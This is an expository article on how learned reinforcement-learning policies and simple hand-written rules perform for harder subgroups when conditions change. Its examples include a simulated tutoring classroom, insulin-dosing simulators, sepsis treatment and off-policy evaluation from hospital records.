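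The debate was mostly about average performance, but performance for people in difficulty matters more here. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a widely used conventional credit score with a newer model and finds that the conventional score misclassifies a substantial fraction of borrowers. These errors are especially common among borrowers with the lowest scores, who are also the most likely to be refused credit.

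### Interest-rate rules in four models of the economy

Economists have tested simple rules under changed conditions more directly. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999) compared rules for setting interest rates in four models of the economy that differ in how prices and spending behave. For each model, they calculated the lowest volatility of output and inflation that could be achieved with a limit on how much the interest rate varied.

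Levin and colleagues then took simple rules that were best in one model and tested them in the other three. These rules set the change in the interest rate according to output and inflation, and they came very close to the best attainable result in every model. Rules with more variables or a longer memory could be tuned to one model but typically performed poorly in the others.

Moving between these models resembles a response shift, because the same interest rate has different effects in each. A rule that keeps raising rates while inflation is too high doesn't need a precise forecast of how the economy will respond, just as the tutoring rule doesn't need to know k. But all four models assume that people form expectations rationally and that prices or wages adjust slowly, so the comparison can't show how the rules would do if those assumptions were false. Later, *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty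 in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models* (Levin, Onatski and colleagues, 2005) found that a simple rule for keeping wage growth steady nearly matched the best policy, even when the model's parameters were uncertain. But the best policy depended heavily on how the model represented wage-setting.

### Changing an existing rule safely

An organisation may want to improve a working rule without risking something worse. But a fixed rule treats people with the same characteristics alike, so the organisation's records don't show how those people would do if treated differently. For example, a college that has always tutored students who score below 60 has no data on how such students do without tutoring. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2025) presents a method that combines the records with an assumption, such as a limit on how sharply outcomes can differ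 between similar people, to find the range of possible results for each untried action. The method then chooses the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose untutored students with scores in the 60s pass 93% of the time, and the college assumes that this rate falls by at most 7 percentage points for each ten-point drop in score. Untutored students in the 50s would then pass at least 86% of the time. With tutoring they pass 95% of the time, but subtracting 0.10 points for the session, as in the earlier examples, leaves 0.85 points per student. This is less than the worst case of 0.86 without tutoring, so the method stops tutoring this band. For students in the 40s, the worst case without tutoring is 0.79. If 94% of them pass with tutoring, which is worth 0.84 after the same subtraction, the method keeps the old rule and continues to tutor them.

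Write V for a policy's actual value and W for its worst-case value. The records already show how people fare under the old rule, so its worst case is its actual value, and

V(old) = W(old) ≤ W(new) ≤ V(new).

The first inequality holds because the method could have chosen the old rule, and the second because the actual value can't be below the worst case. With limited data, the guarantee holds only with high probability and within a margin for sampling error. It also requires the assumption about untried actions to be true.

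The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* reports a simulation in which policies learned by extending a fitted curve to fill in the missing outcomes were much worse on average than the old rule. The cautious method improved on the old rule on average at every setting tested. But it never reached the best policy, however large the sample, because more records from the same rule don't show what the untried actions would do.

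Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a scoring system that advises American judges about people awaiting trial. One part of the system gives points for factors such as a current violent offence, a pending charge and past convictions, and flags anyone with at least four points as at risk of committing a new violent crime. A field experiment compared cases in which the judge did and did not receive the assessment. For people with five points, giving the judge the assessment raised the use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points but did not meaningfully change violent crime, while for people with six points, violent crime fell.

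According to the *Supplemental Appendix*, the method raised the threshold to flag fewer people when the researchers gave a new violent crime little weight relative to a flag, or accepted a lower level of confidence. When they gave a new crime more weight, the worst-case harm of not flagging someone could outweigh the benefit of fewer flags, and the method then kept the old threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that some parts of the system could safely classify people as lower risk, but that the data were uninformative about several others.

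These results depend on the assumptions. When the researchers redesigned the points themselves and allowed pairs of risk factors to interact, they found no safe change at any reasonable confidence level if a violent crime was given more weight than a flag. They also found no safe improvement to the points when they modelled the judges' bail decisions directly, because the assessment had too little effect overall.

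"Safe" also refers to the average in the population that supplied the data. In the tutoring example, suppose 10% of students in the 50s are slow learners, who pass 95% of the time with tutoring and 10% without, while everyone else passes 95% of the time either way. The untutored pass rate is then 86.5%, so the college's assumption holds. Ending tutoring for this band raises the average by 0.015 points per student, but nine out of ten slow learners fail. If half the band are slow learners the following year, ending tutoring lowers the average too.

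## A simulated classroom in which a learned tutor fails the harder class

The clearest example of a learned policy failing a harder subgroup comes from SimEdu, a simulated classroom that Jiang and colleagues described in November 2025. In a simulation, researchers can teach the same kinds of students under several policies, change only the mix of students, and count who passes, which no college can do.

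### The simulated course

Each simulated student has a level of mastery of the course's concepts and a level of motivation. Throughout the course, a program decides whether to offer a tutoring session, which raises mastery but takes up the student's time. In some versions the program observes mastery and motivation directly, while in others it has to estimate them. Some versions also let the program probe students, which improves its estimates but disrupts the students if done too often.

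The reward combines grades, passing the course and free time. Students range from type A, the strongest, to type D, the weakest, and most of the typical class falls in between. The harder classes contain only A and D students, either in equal numbers or with three D students for every A student. This is a population shift because a D student responds to tutoring the same way in every class.

The system also uses its model of the student population to interpret the little it knows about a new student.

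### How the network learns

The learned tutor is a deep Q-network, a method that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) to play video games from screen images. For each action a available in state s, the network outputs Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible for the rest of the course. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

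Estimates for successive weeks have to fit together. If s′ is the state that follows, the correct values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Take the reward from the ten-week course described earlier, with 1 point for a week without tutoring and 20 for a pass, and set γ to 1. Suppose that in the last week a student with a middling score passes with probability 0.9 after a session and 0.5 without one. A session is then worth 18 points and no session 1 + 10 = 11, so the best attainable value in that state is 18. If withholding a session in the week before leads to this state, withholding it is worth 1 + 18 = 19. If a session in that earlier week would lead to a state worth 20, tutoring is better by a single point.

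The network starts with random estimates. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps gathering evidence about both. It stores each decision in a memory, along with the resulting reward and next state. To improve its estimates, it draws random batches from this memory, calculates r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each decision in the batch, and adjusts its weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to that target.

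*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this resembles supervised learning, except that the program generates its own labels. The targets depend on its current estimates, and the stored decisions depend on its past behavior. Standard versions calculate the targets with an older copy of the network, which they update only at intervals, so that the targets don't change with every adjustment to the network.

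The memory reflects the class the network practises on. Mnih and colleagues drew batches of 32 decisions uniformly at random from memory. If 5% of the stored decisions concerned weak students, a batch of 32 would contain 1.6 of them on average, and about one batch in five would contain none.

### The results when the class changes

Jiang and colleagues compared the network with a hand-written rule that tutors each student until their estimated mastery reaches a set limit. They trained one network on the typical class and another on the half-weak class, then tested both networks and the rule on all three classes, with mastery and motivation hidden. The pass rates were as follows.

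| Policy | Typical class | Half weak | Three-quarters weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the typical class | 96.4% | 71.4% | 58.2% |
| Network trained on the half-weak class | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Rule | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% |

In the hardest class, about 42% of students failed when taught by the network trained on typical students, compared with one or two percent under each of the other two policies. Training the network on the typical class instead of the half-weak class lowered the pass rate by 28 percentage points in the half-weak class and 41 points in the three-quarters-weak class.

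Jiang and colleagues describe both the rules and the learned policies as flexible, but say the learned policies struggle to help harder classes. In the table, only the network trained on few weak students struggled. The network trained on the half-weak class was also tested on a harder class, and its pass rate fell by only half a point.

The researchers also changed only the population model, and this made little difference. So the problem doesn't seem to come from the system's explicit expectations about its students, which a college could correct by updating a few numbers. It probably comes from the network's estimates of the value of tutoring, which only retraining would change.

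The rule did better than the network even before the class changed. In the typical class it failed 0.4% of students, while the network trained on that class failed 3.6%, nine times as many. Those failures were already a sign that the network might be withholding sessions from students who needed them. The fall in its pass rate from 96.4% to 71.4% therefore reflects a weakness that existed in the original class and a shift that exposed more students to it.

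### Which students fail

The published averages don't show which students fail in the mixed classes. But both classes contain only A and D students, so the two averages are enough to work out a value for each group. The derivation below uses the published table, and Jiang and colleagues did not report its result.

Write a for the pass rate of A students and d for that of D students. For the network trained on the typical class,

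0.5a + 0.5d = 71.4 and 0.25a + 0.75d = 58.2.

The solution is a = 97.8 and d = 45.0. The average reward is 0.899 in the half-weak class and about 0.804 in the other, and the same calculation gives averages of 1.089 for A students and 0.709 for D students. The table below compares these values with those for the other network and for two fixed policies from the simplest version of the course.

| Policy | A students: pass rate | A students: reward | D students: pass rate | D students: reward |
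|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the typical class | 98% | 1.089 | 45% | 0.709 |
| Network trained on the half-weak class | about 100% | 1.039 | about 99% | 1.001 |
| No tutoring (simplest course) | 97.9% | 1.117 | 3.3% | 0.483 |
| Constant tutoring (simplest course) | 100% | 1.025 | 94.7% | 0.954 |

Almost the whole fall in the average comes from the weak students. The strong ones pass about as often as they would with no tutor. The network helps the weak students somewhat, since hardly any D students pass untutored and 45% pass with its help. But more than half of them still fail, while another network of the same kind helps almost all of them pass in the same simulation.

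The derivation magnifies errors in the published figures, because a is three times the first average minus twice the second. It gives A students impossible pass rates of 100.5% with the network trained on the half-weak class and 101.6% with the rule, so some random error must be present. The estimate for D students is more reliable than this suggests. If the true pass rate for A students is anywhere between 97.9%, their rate without tutoring, and 100%, then each mixed class separately implies that between 43% and 45% of D students pass.

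The derivation also requires each type of student to do as well in one mixed class as in the other. This is reasonable here because the simulated tutor can serve any number of students and changing the population model had little effect.

The network trained on typical students earns 0.050 more from each A student than the other network, mainly by leaving them more free time, and 0.292 less from each D student. If D students make up a share p of a class of these two types, its average reward is higher when

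0.050(1 − p) > 0.292p,

which holds when p is below about 15%. The figure is approximate. If the advantage with A students were 0.04 or 0.06 instead of 0.05, the break-even share would be 12% or 17%.

Near that share, the average reward is a poor guide to how many students fail. In a class with 15% D students, the two networks earn almost the same average reward, but one fails about 10% of the class and the other well under 1%. With 5% D students, the network that fails more students earns a clearly higher average reward, 1.070 against 1.037. It passes 95% of the class, a rate few colleges would find alarming, but fails 55% of the D students.

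### The rule could ask for more information

The comparison between the network and the rule isn't entirely fair, because only the rule could use probes to gather extra information about each student. In the table of pass rates, the networks' scores on their own training classes match those that Jiang and colleagues report for networks without probes. The contrast between 71.4% and 99.6% therefore combines the effect of probes with the difference between a learned policy and a handwritten one.

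Information of this kind can be valuable even when gathering it does harm. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study programs that can choose to measure a hidden state. They apply the idea to an app that encourages physical activity and can survey users about their commitment, though frequent surveys make users less engaged later. They prove that the option to measure can raise the best attainable return despite these delayed effects. The program still needs to measure after it has learned how people respond in general, because each person's state keeps changing in ways it can't predict.

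The two networks in the table are a cleaner comparison, because neither had probes and they trained on different classes. The network trained on the half-weak class passed 99.5% of that class, about the same share as the rule passed with probes, so lack of information didn't make the failures inevitable.

But probes may matter more for a network trained on the typical class than this comparison suggests. Figures from the simplest course roughly show why. If a program must choose between constant tutoring and none, and cannot tell A students from D students, its best choice in a half-weak class is to tutor everyone, which gives an average reward of 0.990. A perfect probe that carried no penalty would let it stop tutoring the A students, raising the average to 1.036. The D students would gain nothing, because they were already being tutored.

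In the easier class, where 5% of students are D students, the best choice without information about which students these are is to tutor nobody, for an average of 1.085. A perfect probe would let the program tutor only the D students, raising the average to 1.109 and the D students' pass rate from 3.3% to 94.7%. In the harder class, the same information mostly saves time.

So a network can do well in the half-weak class without probes by tutoring often. The results suggest that it did, since its reward from A students, 1.039, is much closer to the 1.025 from constant tutoring than to the 1.117 from no tutoring. A network trained on the typical class with probes might have learned to identify weak students and coped much better with the harder classes. But it might also have learned to probe very little. In the example with 5% D students, a perfect probe adds only 0.024 to the average reward,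 so probing everyone would not be worthwhile if each probe reduced that student's reward by more than that.

Jiang and colleagues could separate these explanations by training a network with probes on the typical class and then running it on the harder ones, and by running the rule on the harder classes without probes. Until then, the table is good evidence that the training class matters for a network without probes, but weaker evidence that a rule is better than a network.

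### Unstable training and the choice of a version

Because the network's reward never settled, Jiang and colleagues reported the best saved version. Such instability is common in deep Q-learning, even on much simpler tasks. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025), Wissmann, Hein and colleagues trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart. They removed suspected sources of error one by one, until the program calculated its targets from the true equations of motion. Even so, only 28% of the successive versions balanced the pole reliably. In one run, version 18 succeeded from every starting position, but version 19's performance collapsed.

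Wissmann and colleagues then retrained each version 100 times from the same saved targets, changing only the network's random starting point. Performance still varied widely, and neither training error nor validation error predicted which versions would work. They trace the problem to abrupt jumps in the true values, which occur because a tiny difference in the pole's angle can decide whether it eventually falls. The network smooths over these jumps and sometimes misjudges which action is better. A pass mark could create similar jumps in a course, although chance variation in students' results would soften them.

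The two actions in the classroom often have nearly equal values, which is a more direct reason for the instability. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the gap in value between the best action and the next best is small, even unbiased errors in the estimates can reverse the choice. This changes the data the network learns from next.

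In the simplest course, the average rewards for tutoring nobody and tutoring everybody in the typical class were only 0.004 apart. Suppose a network chose between these options using reward estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. It would pick the option with the lower reward about 39% of the time. This mistake would barely change the reward but would raise the pass rate by almost 16 points. Small errors in training could therefore produce networks that earn similar rewards but treat weak students very differently.

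The figure of 71.4% therefore comes from one chosen version of one network. Another version from the same training run might have passed 60% of the half-weak class, or 90%, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Repeating the training several times and reporting each saved version's results by type of student would show how typical a fall of this size is.

Reporting the best version instead of the last is defensible in itself. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a version on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs for each. Choosing by performance on separate validation episodes gave a better policy than taking the last version in about two-thirds of comparisons. Where performance had fallen furthest from its peak, choosing by validation won or tied every comparison. The study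 tested a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, so its figures may not carry over to deep Q-networks.

The best score among many, however, usually overstates how well that version performs, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues warn that this selection also favours versions whose results vary most. They trained ten networks for each combination of game and algorithm, and found that a single trained network's scores could vary greatly between plays of the same game. The usual remedy is to choose a version on one set of trials and measure it on another. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends a similar two-stage procedure for choosing a learning algorithm's settings, with new random seeds in the second stage.

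This bias could have inflated the original 96.4% somewhat, but it can't explain the 25-point fall in the half-weak class. If the researchers tested 20 saved versions on 500 students each, and every version had a true pass rate of 95%, the highest score would average about 96.8%, less than two points too high.

### From simulated students to real ones

All of these figures come from one simulator and one learning algorithm. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which studies language models that play students, finds that hardly any research has thoroughly tested how closely simulated students resemble real ones. SimEdu's students are sets of numbers that don't hold conversations, but the same question applies to the equations that govern their learning.

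The size of the failure depends heavily on how much tutoring helps in those equations. Constant tutoring raises the pass rate of D students by 91 points in the simplest course, so a policy that withholds it can lower their pass rate greatly. The network trained on typical students produced a little under half the improvement in D students that the other network did. If tutoring could raise a real group's pass rate by only 15 points, a policy with the same shortfall would leave that group's pass rate about 8 points lower. That difference would still matter to the students, but it would be much harder to detect in a class of ordinary size.

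An older simulation with different students and algorithms showed a similar pattern. Clément, Oudeyer and Lopes (2016), in *A Comparison of Automatic Teaching Strategies for Heterogeneous Student Populations*, simulated students who needed to learn six skills in different orders. One teaching program calculated the best long-term sequence of exercises for a particular student model. Another, ZPDES, did not plan long-term. It kept a small set of exercises available, favoured those on which the student had recently improved, and added or retired exercises when success rates passed certain thresholds. Clément and colleagues ran ZPDES once with thresholds tuned to a particular student model and once with settings mostly chosen by hand, with help from a teaching expert.

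When every student matched the model, the long-term planner did best, the tuned version of ZPDES came close, and the hand-set version was slowest. In classes of 600 students that mixed three very different kinds, the methods did not differ significantly after 50 exercises, but after 200 the hand-set version had produced the highest average mastery. When the kinds of student differed only slightly, the hand-set version was behind after 50 exercises but had caught up by 200. Tuning to one kind of student therefore became a disadvantage when many students did not resemble the model.

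The study by Clément and colleagues is only partly comparable to SimEdu. The hand-set program was still a learning algorithm that chose exercises based on each student's results, and the planner used an explicit student model instead of learning by trial and error. The students also differed in the order in which they needed to learn, and no group simply needed more help. Clément and colleagues reported only average mastery for the whole class, so we can't tell from their results whether the tuned programs held everyone back a little or left one kind of student far behind.

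## Simulated patients and control tasks

The failure in the simulated classroom might come from the equations its designers chose. Insulin dosing is a good place to check, because several research groups have tested learned policies on the same family of simulated diabetes patients, and doctors already have written rules to compare those policies with.

### Dosing insulin and scoring the result

People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it as medication. An artificial pancreas delivers it using a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that decides the dose. In the University of Virginia/Padova simulator, each patient is a list of numbers that determine how glucose responds to food and insulin. According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, the first version had 100 adults, 100 adolescents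 and 100 children, who varied about as much as real patients do. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it as a substitute for preclinical trials of automatic insulin pumps.

The usual score is *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Ten percentage points are worth 2.4 hours a day. This score treats high and low glucose alike, although a severe low can kill within hours while high glucose mostly does its damage over years. Researchers therefore also report a risk index, which for a glucose level g is

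risk(g) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)]².

The index is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and close to 8 at both ends of the range. It reaches about 22 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL, so a reading 20 mg/dL below the range counts as much as one 70 mg/dL above it.

Two hand-written rules serve as comparisons. One is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which some commercial pumps use. It sets the insulin dose by adding three terms, which depend on the size of the gap between current glucose and a target, the gap's accumulated total and its rate of change. Like the tutoring threshold, PID responds to measured need. But insulin acts slowly, so a dose that follows the rise in glucose after a meal comes late. Fox, Lee and colleagues call this PID's main weakness in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020).

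The other rule, basal-bolus dosing, avoids the delay by requiring patients to announce their meals. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a patient who needs D units of insulin a day gets a steady background supply, plus one unit for every 500/D grams of carbohydrate in a meal. A further correction at mealtimes assumes that each unit lowers glucose by 1800/D mg/dL.

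### Policies that meet new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned diabetes treatment policies on virtual patients not seen in training. They used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which are designed to raise the return while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. With each algorithm, they trained nine policies, one for every combination of three types of diabetes and three age groups. Each policy trained on one virtual patient and then treated nine others. Policies that had stayed within their safety limits in training often exceeded them with the new patients.

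The basal-bolus formula shows how large such an error can be. Suppose an adult needs 50 units of insulin a day and a child needs 20, and both are at the target of 140 mg/dL and about to eat 20 grams of carbohydrate. The adult should get 2 units and the child 0.8. If a policy has learned the adult's dose and gives it to the child, the child gets 1.2 units too many. Each extra unit lowers the child's glucose by 90 mg/dL, so it ends up near 32, far below the threshold of 54 for severely low glucose. The formula gets both doses right only because it uses an existing estimate of each patient's daily insulin need, D.

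This test is more extreme than the classroom test, where only the share of weak students changed. Most of the new patients are unlike any patient in training, which is a response shift. The result shows that meeting a safety limit on one patient does not carry over to others, but it is weaker evidence about a policy trained on a broad mix of patients in the wrong proportions.

### A separate policy for each patient

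Training a policy on the patient who will use it removes the shift, and policies trained this way have usually beaten PID. Fox and colleagues ranked three methods for each virtual patient, with 1 as the best rank. Without meal announcements, policies trained from scratch had an average rank of 1.33, transferred policies 1.7 and PID 2.97, so PID came last for almost every patient. With announcements, the learned policy averaged 1.07, PID 2.13 and basal-bolus dosing 2.8.

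Later work has mostly agreed. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for each of 30 virtual patients. The median time in range was 87.5%, against 76.5% for PID, even though only PID had information about meals. The winner was partly a hand-written rule itself, however. The program multiplied every dose the policy chose by

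(g / 112.517) × (g / g₋₁)²,

where g is the latest glucose reading and g₋₁ the one before. It also reduced doses at night and stopped insulin below 80 mg/dL.

Zhao and colleagues' results for individual patients also show that averages by age group miss most of the variation between patients. Average time in range was 88.7% for adults, 87.4% for adolescents and 83.0% for children, so children were the hardest group to keep in range, though this does not mean that they need more insulin. But individual adults ranged from 77.2% to 97.8%, and the worst result in each age group was about 77%.

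Huang and colleagues found a much larger gap between adults and children. They too trained a separate policy for each patient, added a safety filter, and compared the result with basal-bolus dosing. The percentages of time were as follows.

| Method | Adults: in range | Children: in range | Children: below 70 | Children: above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with filter | 72.5% | 55.2% | 3.2% | 41.6% |
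| Basal-bolus rule | 69.9% | 66.5% | 8.0% | 25.2% |

Each day, children spent 2.7 hours longer in range under the rule than under the learned policy, but more than an hour longer with low glucose. The rule also received 20 minutes' notice of each meal, which the policy did not. The learned policy's lead among adults is doubtful because the published percentages for the rule in adults add up to more than 103%, an error larger than the lead.

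If the adult figures are right, they resemble the classroom figures. The learned method has the higher average time in range when children make up less than about 19% of patients, and the rule has the higher average above that share. But a clinic knows each patient's age, so it could use the rule for children only.

Population shift cannot explain the result for children, because each policy was trained and used on the same child. Huang and colleagues give two explanations. The more plausible one is that children's glucose fluctuates more and reacts more strongly to insulin. They also attribute the result partly to children supplying only 28% of the training data, which is hard to reconcile with a separate policy for each patient. The learned policies mostly erred by leaving glucose too high, which for these children is a form of undertreatment.

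Training a separate policy for each real patient is also impractical. Zhao and colleagues needed more than 4,000 simulated days, or about eleven years, to train each policy, and treatment failed frequently during training. They note that a trained policy often works only for the patient it was trained on. Any real system will therefore have to start by treating patients it was not trained on.

### A filter that forecasts glucose

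Kwon and colleagues tested a way to make an existing policy safer for a new patient without retraining it. The policy proposes a dose, a forecasting model adapted to the patient predicts the glucose response, and a filter blocks the dose if the prediction violates a fixed safety rule. In the example above, a policy trained on the adult would propose 2 units for the child. A forecaster adapted to the child would predict 32 mg/dL, so the filter would block the dose, but a forecaster still fitted to the adult would predict 140 mg/dL, and the filter would allow it.

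The filter raised time in range by 13 to 14% for the stronger algorithms. Kwon and colleagues also tried a purely rule-based filter, which ran much faster than the predictive one. They warn against relying too heavily on such filters, because the forecasts may fail during events that the model does not include.

Systems differ in what they do after blocking a dose. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar system that forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes and tests whether it will stay high enough and fall slowly enough, with a margin for forecasting error. If the proposed dose fails, the system searches between zero and that dose for the largest one that passes. If none passes, it gives no insulin. Huang and colleagues' system simulates several sequences of doses, discards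 any that would take glucose below 54 mg/dL, and chooses the best of the rest. If every sequence is unsafe, a hand-written formula sets the dose.

These two filters guard against too much insulin. They are much less useful when a policy gives too little, which was the main problem for the children under Huang and colleagues' policies. Forecasting and filtering together raised the children's time in range only from 53.2% to 55.2%. Similarly, a filter that could only cancel tutoring sessions would not have helped the weak students in the classroom, who failed because the network withheld tutoring. A filter for that problem would have to forecast the result of doing nothing and be able to order help.

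### One sepsis policy for everyone

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what patients lose when one policy serves everybody. They studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and used hospital records to fit a separate simulator to each of 770 patients. They then trained three kinds of policy: one for the whole population, one for each cluster of patients who responded similarly, and one for each individual. They tested all three kinds on the same 70 patients, whom they had left out when training the population and cluster policies.

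After 96 hours, with treatment at fixed intervals, the average organ-failure score (lower is better) was 7.34 under the population policy, 6.61 under the cluster policy and 5.63 under the individual policy. The individual policy trained on the same simulated patient it later treated, so it is a reference point and not a realistic option. The cluster policy closed about 43% of the gap between the population and individual policies, and 71% of patients had a better final score under the cluster policy than under the population policy.

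A hospital might not achieve even that, because the researchers clustered patients using models of how each one responds. They built each model from the patient's own record, which does not yet exist at admission. They also trained each policy only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

Better grouping did not help every algorithm. In tests on ten patients, with policies learned from fixed records, one method got nearly all of its improvement from clustering, while another improved only with fully individual data. With a third, the cluster policy did worse than the population policy. Grouping patients who respond alike helps only if the algorithm can learn from the smaller amount of data in each group.

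### Robots, cars and frozen policies

Most research on changed conditions uses simulated robots, and the change affects every run rather than the mix of people being served. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reanalyse several such tests in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a policy for a running robot scored 5,751 without disturbances. Small random errors in the robot's sensor readings lowered the score to 901, while errors of the same nominal size in its movements lowered it only to 3,790.

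The ranking of the methods also depends on the type of disturbance. One driving policy scored slightly higher in mildly different weather than in training, but lost 96% of its training score on unfamiliar road layouts. In a robotic hand test, the method that was most robust to large colour changes lost 81% of its success rate when the camera moved a long way. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. By the same reasoning, a dosing policy that tolerates a noisy sensor may still fail patients who respond unusually to insulin.

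*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, tests the effects of change more systematically, with 220 disturbance settings in four families of tasks. It compares standard algorithms with robust ones, which alter the training objective or the training data to prepare for change. The robust algorithms scored higher at each of four levels of shift, but both kinds got worse as the shift grew. These scores are again averages over tasks in which no group of people needs more help than another, so they do not show whether a robust algorithm would protect a harder subgroup.

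Sometimes retraining is not an option, for example because a hospital would have to validate the new policy from the beginning. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) examines ways to adjust a frozen policy towards a new goal. Suppose the policy proposes a dose with mean m₁ and variance v₁, and a second model, built for the new goal, proposes one with mean m₂ and variance v₂. Multiplying the two bell curves, with weight α on the second, gives a dose of

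[(1 − α)m₁/v₁ + αm₂/v₂] / [(1 − α)/v₁ + α/v₂].

The more certain proposal gets more weight. If the frozen policy proposes 2 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, the second model proposes 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and α is one half, the combined dose is 2.12 units. An uncertain adjustment therefore does little harm, even if it is wrong. If the second model's proposal were wrong but also had a standard deviation of 0.5, the dose would be 3 units.

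The study tested a change over time, a change in subgroups and two artificial changes. Methods that kept the frozen policy had returns within a narrow range across all four shifts. They also stayed close to the original policy when the second model was poor or random, while methods that relied on the second model alone collapsed. Staying close to a validated policy limits new damage, but it also keeps any faults the policy already has. If the policy already undertreats a subgroup, that subgroup can keep doing badly while the average return stays stable.

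### What a simulation can establish

As in the classroom study, Wang and colleagues could hold everything fixed except the policy. Over enough runs, any difference in average results must therefore come from the policies, including any luck in their training. These studies and the classroom study show that a learned policy can do badly because of whom it trained on, and that the same person could have done better under another policy.

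The size of the effect, however, depends on the designers' choices. Zhao and colleagues observe that smaller meals make glucose easier to control. Their virtual adults ate 290 to 400 grams of carbohydrate a day, while an earlier controller kept glucose in range 89.6% of the time in adults who ate only 180 grams. Results for PID, the comparison rule, also vary. It left glucose below 70 mg/dL for an average of 22% of the time in Liu and colleagues' six virtual adults, but for a median of only 2.9% in Zhao and colleagues' 30 patients of all ages. A learned policy's lead over PID can therefore partly reflect how well PID was tuned.

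A simulator cannot show whether real people differ in the ways its equations assume. If real children vary more than the virtual ones, a policy that passes every simulated test may still harm some of them. If they vary less, the simulations exaggerate the danger. Real patients also forget to announce snacks, disconnect pumps and override advice, and each of these habits may be more common in some groups. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that even a test against a mathematical worst case is falsely reassuring if it leaves out the change that actually occurs.

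There is much less evidence from real patients. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a small randomised crossover trial in which patients spent 86.1% of the time with their glucose in range using a neural-network controller, and 87.5% using an established controller that uses a glucose model to plan doses. The review does not describe the network as a product of reinforcement learning, so the trial does not test the policies above. No comparable trial has yet tested whether those policies' large advantages over PID in simulation hold in real patients.

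## Records from hospitals, health programmes and tutoring platforms

Hospitals, health programmes and tutoring companies hold records of decisions about real people and what happened afterwards. Researchers can train a policy on these records and estimate its performance before using it to treat or teach anyone. This estimation, called off-policy evaluation, is difficult because the records contain only the results of the decisions that were actually made.

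### Estimating results for an untried policy

The most direct method, importance weighting, uses the records in which doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Each record gets the weight

w = π(a | s) / b(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a | s) is the probability that the doctors chose it. A record of a rare choice counts for more, because it has to represent all the similar patients who received something else.

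Suppose a hospital has records of 900 mildly ill patients and 100 severely ill ones. Doctors gave intensive treatment to 10% of the mild patients and 95% of the severe ones, and a new policy would give everyone standard treatment. The records contain 810 mild patients who received standard treatment, each with a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, but only five severe patients who received it, each with a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. If three of the five survived, the estimated survival rate for severe patients under the new policy is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. If one more of the five had died, that estimate would fall to 40%, and the estimate for the whole hospital would fall by 2 percentage points.

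Analysts often summarise the problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. In this example, the estimate for severe patients rests on five people, even though the overall effective sample size is 333, which may look sufficient.

When treatment involves several decisions, the weights multiply, and a record counts only if the doctors agreed with the new policy every time. In one set of sepsis records, the average stay in intensive care includes 16 decisions. If doctors agreed with a new policy half the time, independently at each decision, a stay of that length would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of matching in full, and the set has only 21,189 stays. Shorter stays would match more often, so they would make up most of the records that counted.

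Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this problem by fitting a model that predicts the return from taking each action and then following the new policy. The model gives an estimate even when few records match, but it assumes that patterns in the other records hold for these patients. Doubly robust methods combine such a model with importance weights. All of these methods normally assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

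### Too few of the sickest patients

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) provides an early example of the shortage of severe cases. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

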